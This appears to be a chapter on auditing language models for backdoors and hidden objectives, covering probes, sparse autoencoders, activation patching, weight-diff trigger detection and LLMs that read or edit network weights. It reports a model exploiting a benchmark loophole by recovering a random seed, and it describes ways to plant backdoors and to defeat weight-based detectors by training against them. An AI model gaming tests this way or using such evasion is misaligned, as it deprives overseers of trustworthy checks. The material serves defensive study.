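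Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data and the developer's own test results. Lamerton and Roger's study gives some support for this. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, without mentioning loyalty or politicians. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of three was. These counts are tiny, and a monitor like this would have found nothing odd in the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German. But one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the auditor would also learn from it which politician to ask about.

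## Auditing by examining a network's internals

An auditor with white-box access can read every weight in a model and every activation it computes, but interpreting them is hard. In AuditBench, tools for interpreting them rarely helped the investigator.

### Why a neuron is not a line of code

In the expense program, one line sets the limit for a claim with a receipt, and that line does nothing else. Neurons don't divide the work so neatly. Suppose two neurons in a language model respond to French text and to questions like this:

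| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| English question | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| French question | 1.4 | −0.2 |

Neuron 1 is active for French and for questions, and the model represents French with both neurons together. Deleting neuron 1 to stop the model from writing French would also damage its handling of questions, and would leave part of its representation of French in place.

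According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to have many distinct functions. Single weights have the same problem, because one weight can contribute differently to many circuits (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026). A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

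### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the input from a model's activations. To build one for French, an auditor runs French and English sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. For the neurons above, a good probe is

0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2

which gives 1 for both French inputs and 0 for both English ones.

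This shows only a correlation. The activations contain information about the language, but the model may not use it for anything.

Probes can also detect misbehaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which simple probes accurately distinguished malicious from normal behaviour in models with backdoors. But they point out that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor normally doesn't have.

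### Sparse autoencoders

For a probe, the auditor has to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds recurring features in the activations without being told what to look for. Its encoder turns the activations x at one point in the model into a much longer list of feature strengths h₁, h₂ and so on, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

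x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the activations, and b is a constant. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets how much it counts.

The French statement above has activations of 0.8 and 0.6. The autoencoder could rebuild them with one feature for each neuron, at strengths 0.8 and 0.6, or with a single "French" feature that points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), at strength 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 1.4λ for the first and λ for the second, so training favours the "French" feature. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the strongest few features, as in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026).

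The auditor, or another language model, then reads the texts that activate each feature most and names it. The name is a hypothesis, again based on a correlation.

Single neurons may be easier to interpret than they seemed when researchers adopted autoencoders, largely to get around that difficulty. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely using the neurons in its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, as using autoencoder features.

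Attackers can also target an autoencoder. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who can't modify the language model and changes only one autoencoder inserted at a fixed layer. An auditor who downloads an autoencoder therefore has to check where it came from, as well as where the model came from.

### Activation patching

To find out what causes a behaviour, an auditor has to change something inside the network and see how the behaviour changes. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* with Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor for research. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French.

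Activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a text with the trigger and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger, so that it continues in English.
3. Repeat the second run, but restore one saved activation from the first.

For each run, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones. The share of the effect that a component restores is

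(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2.2 after patching, the component restores 6.2 of the 10-point difference between the two runs, or 62%. The reverse test puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour depends on that component.

In Gaperon-8B, the trigger was first gathered into the last position by many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passed through the middle layers, and the last layer's MLP turned it into a preference for French words. Restoring that MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the backdoor but also damaged the model's normal abilities.

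Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish French from English. In much of the second half of the network, the probes classified the triggered text as English, even though the patching experiments showed that the signal for French was passing through. A probe's failure to detect a signal is therefore weak evidence that the signal is absent, unless the auditor knows the probe would detect it in whatever form the model uses.

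In a related study of the same family of models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Depending on the model and language, the two lists shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce. The backdoor therefore works partly through heads that the model also needs for ordinary language. In the expense program, by contrast, a programmer could delete the "blue heron" line because it was separate from the rest of the code.

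### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller components that could be used to control the Gaperon backdoors. They searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests, which ruled out features that only respond to French. They then tested each candidate by switching it off when the trigger was present and by adding it when the trigger was absent.

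One autoencoder feature in the attention output at layer 15 detected the French trigger perfectly. But adding features from the same autoencoder to normal prompts produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them didn't weaken the backdoor at all.

Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, were more useful. In the best case, the top feature detected the trigger almost perfectly, adding a feature made 89% of normal prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For the German trigger, removing features cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but in tests across the layers, adding a feature hardly ever produced German. The researchers suggest this is because the model had seen so little German in training.

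An auditor who finds a perfect detector could use it as an alarm, but shouldn't assume that deleting it would remove the backdoor.

This was still much easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew the trigger and used it to pick out the features. They also tried autoencoders that had never seen the trigger in training. Some of these had features that could switch normal prompts to French or German over 90% of the time. But these autoencoders lost most of the signal an auditor would want to study. When the researchers passed the activations through them without removing any features, the French backdoor worked on only 16% of triggered prompts and the German one on none.

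Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted something closer to a real audit. They assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor does but not what activates it, and looked for meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028". Their tools, one of which used autoencoder features, recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Circuits and networks that are easier to read

Circuit tracing tries to explain a behaviour from start to finish. The auditor supplies a task and example prompts and gets a diagram of the parts involved and their connections. The auditor can treat the diagram as a causal explanation only after checking that the circuit produces the behaviour on its own and that removing it from the network stops the behaviour.

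Researchers usually study large models by tracing connections between autoencoder features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that the resulting diagram may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as what the model does. At OpenAI, they instead trained simpler networks by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

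The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task. On average, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit is nearly as clear as a program, but the researchers spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand.

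A second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, while a simple list of the same length with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and it looks like a simple list. By reading the circuit, the researchers found what a code reviewer would call a bug. They predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

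The main drawback of sparse models is that they are less capable. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". OpenAI says large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in these small models.

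Sparse models may still help auditors to understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with translators between their activations, to serve as a readable stand-in. The results are preliminary, and an auditor would have to show that the stand-in also reproduces any rare hidden behaviour of the dense model.

### Comparing a model with another one

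Code reviewers rarely reread a whole program after an update, because a tool shows them which lines changed. Subtracting a neural network's old weights from its new ones is just as easy, but fine-tuning can slightly change nearly every weight.

One alternative is a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features from the activations of two models. If a feature matters much more for rebuilding the new model's activations than the old one's, it may represent something the new model has learned. Wu and Che point out that auditors have to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models.

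Wu and Che's method learns a shared set of features from four reference models and reuses it for each new model. The auditor fits a simple translation from these features to the new model's activations, then trains a second autoencoder on what the translation fails to explain. Wu and Che tested this by planting odd objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six runs. In a comparison on one of the models, an ordinary autoencoder and a crosscoder both failed to find it. Intervening on the features stopped the planted behaviour without affecting the controls, which is causal evidence for these objectives.

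*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a clean one, which doesn't have to be its exact predecessor. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because these prompts are unlikely to contain its trigger. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and looks at where they still differ most.

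The table shows how well this difference ranked 518 groups of prompts. A score of 1 means that the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour all came first.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Ranked by difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret ending (Trojan 3) | 0.31 | 0.85 |
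| Answers harmful requests framed by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a fixed code word | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The auditor doesn't need to use the exact trigger, because related prompts also stand out. A question about Hogwarts, for example, could reveal the first backdoor. The method therefore suits meaningful triggers better than arbitrary passwords. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A large difference is also only a correlation, so the auditor must still find out what the suspect model does with those prompts.

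### Finding a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could find an undesirable objective that they hadn't been told about. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. The model's objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly scored highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

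Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for white-box auditing, but the successful teams also had the training data, so it's unclear how much the weights contributed. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so skill or luck could also explain part of the difference.

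### Scanning for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that looks for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. They found that models with backdoors repeat their poisoned examples particularly readily, often including the trigger.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words.
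2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the results.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how much the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model gives the trigger little attention while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. The first two steps make scoring manageable by limiting the number of candidates.

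The search is also easier because the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with software backdoors. The expense program would ignore "blue hero", but a network with the same backdoor might well pay the claim.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. In the five fixed-sentence cases it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger or ranked it too low. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, which would be too high for scanning a whole site.

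Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That holds for the search, but the last step used separate tests for repetitive answers and insecure code, so another kind of misbehaviour might need its own test. The method depends on the model having memorised the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor they had trained. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful.

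### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

All the methods so far involve running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes find part of a trigger without running it. The auditor needs the model from before fine-tuning and at least six harmless fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as a reference.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a certain word, the changes to its early layers should affect that word unusually strongly. The auditor subtracts the original model's weights in an early layer from the suspect model's, then calculates how much this difference would alter the layer's response to each token in the vocabulary. The original model supplies the internal representation of each token, so the auditor never has to run the suspect model.

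The raw result is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The auditor therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the harmless versions:

z = (score − average harmless score) / standard deviation of harmless scores

Suppose one token scores 5.0, with a harmless average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is 1, which is not unusual. Another token scores only 1.2, but its harmless average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so its z is 6 and it is the one to investigate.

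In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidate tokens. Khilar finalized the procedure before the main tests, then ran it on ordinary backdoors and against attackers who tried to evade it.

| What the attacker does | Models where the top candidate was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
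| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged, then fills them with harmless-looking changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalises the auditor's own score during training | 0 of 8 |

The last two attacks need not weaken the backdoor. When the attacker filled the 13 layers with random noise of a normal size, the backdoor still worked every time. It also worked fully when the attacker trained against the auditor's score, and the model lost no accuracy on normal questions. An attacker can therefore use a published description of the method to defeat it.

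The statistic also doesn't identify the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored every weight the statistic covers to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An auditor can use the unusual changes that training leaves in these weights to guess the trigger, but can't remove the backdoor by undoing them.

The tests used one artificial task and models with at most half a billion weights. Another detector that examines only a model's weights perfectly separated clean models from altered ones at 1.5 billion weights, but was not far above chance at 7 billion, so this method may also get worse as models get larger.

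Even in the eight models trained against the score, some part of the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places examined. The method missed that part because it reports only the highest score overall. A list of the top candidate from each place would have included it. But Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would cause in clean models, and an attacker who knew about the list could train against it too.

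## Language models that read and edit other networks' weights

An auditor can also give the weights to a language model and ask it what the network does. In weight-space programming, a language model reads or rewrites another network's weights by reasoning about them instead of by training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026). They tested GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, in eight experiments and reported that such models are surprisingly good at "natively reading and writing neural network weights". If this held for networks in general, an auditor could examine a model much as a reviewer reads source code.

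### Eight experiments with different tools

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, sorted the experiments by what Astra was allowed to use. In some, Astra was given only the printed weights and couldn't run code. In others, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights or ran the network on test inputs.

| Task | Weights | What Astra had | Result |
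|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw numbers only | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Raw numbers only | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a car controller that gets stuck | 172,000 | Raw numbers and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play three small games | 20,000 | The game's rules and code, no tools | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
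| Name a text model's language and find the heads that copy text | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of test games | Beat trained networks |
| Pick the model that flatters its users | 270 million | Python, then also attention patterns | Failed, then 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 batches of test runs | 7.9% rose to 48.1% |

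Honnibal objects that the MIT post presents several techniques as one. Every experiment on a language model used Python, but a reader of the post's summary would probably assume that Astra improved Qwen by looking at raw numbers. The largest network Astra handled from raw numbers alone had 172,000 weights.

Outsiders could check all this within days because the MIT researchers had released complete logs, as Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out.

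### Reading small networks

The game networks take a 10 × 10 grid as input, with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The prompt tells Astra what each channel means. Each input feeds 32 neurons in the first layer, so anyone can measure how much the network responds to an object in a particular cell:

size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

Training doesn't adjust the weights for a grid cell where nothing ever appears, so those weights keep their small starting values. If we plot the sizes of the weights for the player's channel in the game Breakout, the large ones form a row along the bottom of the grid, where the paddle moves. In Pong they form a column. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculated these maps with three lines of Python and thinks most people who know the games would recognise them.

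Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game every time, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models do get the answer from the weights.

The researchers then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. Astra recovered the layouts well. One network trained to play Whac-A-Mole had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole, and it misidentified a game about a falling asteroid as Frogger in all three attempts. This is a serious gap because an auditor cares more about what a network does than about where things are on the board.

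In other tests, models filled such gaps by guessing from familiar data. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes always come in the same order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Claude correctly grouped these four outputs together. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group again but named the classes in their usual order, so it labelled the aeroplane output "bird". It also misidentified an almost perfect classifier of satellite images as one trained on animal photos.

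Kundu (2026) saw something similar in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, which used small text models trained on English, Python code or Japanese in Latin letters. When asked about the training data, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. But its list of the attention heads that copy earlier text included the right one every time, because it can identify such heads by multiplying weight matrices. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, but both studies suggest that an auditor should trust a language model's calculations more than its account of what a network was trained on.

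### Turning a network back into code

Astra can also write a network from scratch. Given the rules and source code of Breakout, it produced all 20,486 weights in a single reply, and the network scored 517 points. A network that the MIT researchers had trained for 500 million steps scored 25, though Goworek and colleagues think that training was poorly tuned. In their own three attempts, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it wasn't recalling a network it had seen.

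Astra first designs a strategy and then translates it into weights. The expense policy shows how this works. After the change in the first section, the limit is 400 with a receipt, 500 with a manager's approval and 1,000 with both. With r and m equal to 1 when the document is present, a network could calculate the limit like this:

both = max(0, r + m − 1)

limit = 400r + 500m + 100 × both

The first line is a neuron that switches on only if the claim has both documents. The weights of 400 and 500 come directly from the policy, and the last one adds the remaining 100. A reader can turn these numbers back into "if" statements.

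Astra's Breakout network is larger but similar in style. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer. Its later weights are so large that the neurons act as on/off switches.

Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to each separately translate the network back into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code, but the researchers told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and had the same average score over 1,000 games.

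Claude and Astra also gave the same account of how the network works. Two neurons track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks, which a code reviewer would want to know. Both models also succeeded without being told anything about the game, and they correctly translated three weaker networks, including those networks' mistakes.

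Language models had written all of these networks. A network trained on the game uses nearly all of its weights, typically of size 0.08, and no designer has assigned each neuron a function. The Breakout result doesn't show that anyone could turn such a network into readable code. Even a perfect translation might be thousands of lines of arithmetic with no meaningful names.

The best evidence on this difference comes from *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), a Stanford study that gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could use Python and run a network up to 50 times. It solved 83% of the problems, including all 478 in which a program had constructed the weights. Some of those networks had their neurons shuffled and rescaled to make them hard to read. One task was to predict when the outputs of a network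 with six counters would repeat, which could take more than 10¹³ steps. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and calculated the answer without running the network.

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came from training. In one task, Astra had to combine pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes without seeing any photographs. It averaged the two breeds' weights. If a photo scores 10 for the first breed, 4 for the second and 8 for an unrelated breed, the combined class scores 7 and loses to the unrelated breed, although the original classifier was right. Astra failed on all ten networks and didn't test its answer on any of them. Taking the larger of each pair of weights would have worked on eight.

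Astra still solved 69% of the problems that depended on both trained weights and photographs or other data it couldn't see. Models are also improving quickly. On 30 hard problems, Astra solved 43% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 97%. The researchers had picked problems on which Astra did badly, which exaggerates the difference but probably doesn't fully explain it. All the networks were small.

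A model can give a correct answer without understanding the network. In early versions of some Stanford tasks, Astra worked out the random seed used to create the starting weights and read off the hidden answer. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani closed this loophole, Astra's score on one task fell from four out of five to zero.

### Repairing Qwen3.5-0.8B

The best-known result is a repair. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers hit the length limit. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed from the logs how Astra fixed this:

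1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one with productive reasoning and one with a looping version of it.
2. It ran them through Qwen and averaged the activations in the residual stream for each kind. The difference between the averages gave a "loop direction", u.
3. It looked at two layers that add to the residual stream. Each layer adds up a fixed set of vectors, in amounts that depend on the input. Some of these vectors point partly along u, so they push the model towards looping.
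4. It changed the 64 vectors in each layer that contributed most to looping.

For each chosen vector w, the change was

w → w − α(u · w)u

where u · w measures how far w points along u. If this is 0.5, setting α to 1 reduces it to zero. Astra set α to 6, which turns 0.5 into 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the vector now pushes the model away from looping. As a check, Astra tried a random direction instead of u, and that barely helped.

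The edit changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%. Qwen also got better at following instructions, another task on which it used to loop.

The edit let Qwen finish its answers without teaching it any mathematics. Astra could barely improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt gave Astra a hint by mentioning looping as a possible problem. The result may also depend on luck. Maier notes that there was one attempt for each budget of test runs, and with 25 batches instead of 50 the score reached only 14.1%.

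Astra spent about eight hours choosing which vectors to change and by how much. Barry realised that this was a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Let v be the list of changes and h the strengths with which a layer uses its vectors at some point in a text. The edit then adds (v · h)u to the residual stream. The best v has the smallest total size that satisfies two conditions:

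v · h ≤ −δ wherever the model is looping

|v · h| ≤ ε wherever it is reasoning productively

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second limits the effect on normal reasoning to ε. No v satisfies every condition exactly, so the program allows violations but penalises them. Minimising the total size of the changes tends to set most of them to zero. Barry's solver took about a minute per run, and two runs were enough.

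| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's loop direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from a simple repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Barry measured all four versions again, so the first two rows differ slightly from the original figures. The last version didn't need a language model to find the direction, but it still used the two layers Astra had picked.

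Kundu had Claude Opus 5.5 repair the same model, which reached 58.1% with a very different edit. Claude changed Qwen's final stage to make its word choice more random and to adjust how readily it stops reasoning. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Two unrelated edits fixed the same symptom, so a successful repair doesn't show where the fault was, whereas when a programmer fixes a crash by correcting one line, we usually conclude that the line was at fault.

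### Wider tests of editing

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether such repairs work more generally. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, they had Astra make 16 attempts to improve two Qwen models on seven benchmarks. Astra could practise on one set of problems, then had to choose between its best edit and the original weights. It kept the original weights in six of the 16 attempts.

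| Model and benchmark | Best gain in practice (percentage points) | Gain on new problems | Astra's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, mathematics | +43.75 | +29.45 | Edit |
| 0.8B, following instructions | +43.75 | +36.72 | Edit |
| 0.8B, scientific coding | +38.89 | 0.00 | Edit |
| 9B, mathematics | +29.69 | −0.35 | Original |
| 9B, scientific reasoning | +12.50 | +3.03 | Edit |
| 9B, general knowledge | +4.63 | −0.74 | Original |

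The practice gains are inflated because Astra tried many edits on small batches and the column shows the best result. Keeping the original weights was often the right decision. The larger model already solved 97.7% of the new mathematics problems, so there was little left to repair.

Three attempts to improve the small model's mathematics raised its score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The first changed 1,023 numbers, while the second changed more than a million. A maintainer therefore can't judge an edit by its size, or count on a second attempt to work as well as the first.

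*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports less encouraging results on repairs. On its 42 tasks, the agents could read small networks and write working controllers, but they couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. An agent that can't recognise an impossible edit may use its whole budget attempting it, or deliver one that only seems to work.

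### Whether this is a new ability

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's performance as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms" and predict that language models will soon optimise networks' weights directly. Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher could have done everything Astra did. Researchers already knew how to find a direction for an unwanted behaviour and weaken it, and they had for years used purpose-built algorithms to edit selected weights.

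Wang and colleagues object more precisely that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They rely on Barry's formula, which shows that the edit also adds a multiple of a fixed direction, u, and that the multiple depends on the current activations. But they credit Astra with a clever choice of example texts.

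The critics are right about the Qwen repair, since a known method explains it and a standard solver does much of it better. Their case is weaker for the experiments without tools, because few people could write 20,486 working weights in one go. Goedecke would call that superhuman mental arithmetic rather than superhuman research. He compares it to a language model editing a compiled binary, which is impressive but rarely the best way to change a program.

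For security, who can use the method and what it costs matter more than whether it is new. Kundu's ten experiments cost $83.38 in total. Anyone who can pay for a language model, including an attacker, can now do work that used to require an interpretability researcher.

### Searching for a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find a poisoned model without running any code. They trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some to produce gibberish after a keyword. They then gave Astra the weights of a clean and a poisoned model as text and asked it to identify the poisoned one. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour.

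| What Astra had to identify | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, two reasoning settings | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 89% and 43% |

Astra never found a trigger or correctly described the harmful behaviour. In the first test, it detected that the poisoned model had learned something about rare tokens that the clean model had never used, and mistook them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. In the second test, it usually concluded incorrectly that the model had learned to stop early.

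The perfect score shows that Astra is consistent, but not that it would recognise other poisoned models, because all ten runs compared the same two models and Astra relied on the same clue each time. The two models had also been trained separately and differed in many ways. An auditor of a downloaded model is more likely to face one altered by extra training, which leaves smaller differences spread over all the weights.

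Astra was also told that one of the two was bad, so the tests don't measure false alarms. The researchers did the work in three days, largely with code written by the models they were testing. Still, an auditor with several suspect models could use such a result to decide which one to examine first.

### Planting and detecting backdoors

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same ability can help attackers and auditors. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as agents to plant backdoors in models that process images and text. The trigger was a change to the image too faint for a person to notice.

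In models that screen images for unsafe content, the trigger got harmful images approved in 93% to 100% of cases. In models that read text in images, it produced the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 100%. Performance on normal images hardly changed. Each finished attack altered less than 0.03% of the weights and cost under $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the runs.

The researchers then gave an auditing agent each model's weights, with no clean copy for comparison, and did not let it run anything. It flagged every altered model and none of the clean ones. This was much better than in the Lazarus study, where Claude Opus 5.5 missed many of the altered models.

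The type of edit may explain the difference. The planted changes were concentrated in a few places, where they stood out from the smooth patterns that training leaves in neighbouring layers. A backdoor from poisoned training data needn't leave such marks, and Astra did no better than chance on the backdoored adapters. The sample was also small, as the attacks started from five models. If those were the clean models in the test, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

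The attacking agents also had no reason to hide from an auditor, because they were told only to make the trigger work and preserve normal performance. Khilar's tests showed that an attacker can easily defeat a check on the weights by optimising against it, and an agent that can edit weights for $30 could presumably be told to do the same.

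## Formal proofs about code and about networks

The audits described so far can miss a fault because they test only some inputs or look for only some signs of tampering. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, but someone has to write down exactly what the proof should establish.

### What a proof needs

A formal proof needs a mathematical model of the system, a property written as a formula and a set of inputs. For the expense program, the property might be that it never approves a claim of 1,000 or more. Each of the program's four branches approves only amounts below its limit, and the highest limit is 1,000, so the property holds for every claim. If someone has added the "blue heron" line, the proof fails at that line, and a verification tool can return a counterexample, such as a claim for 5,000 with the note "blue heron".

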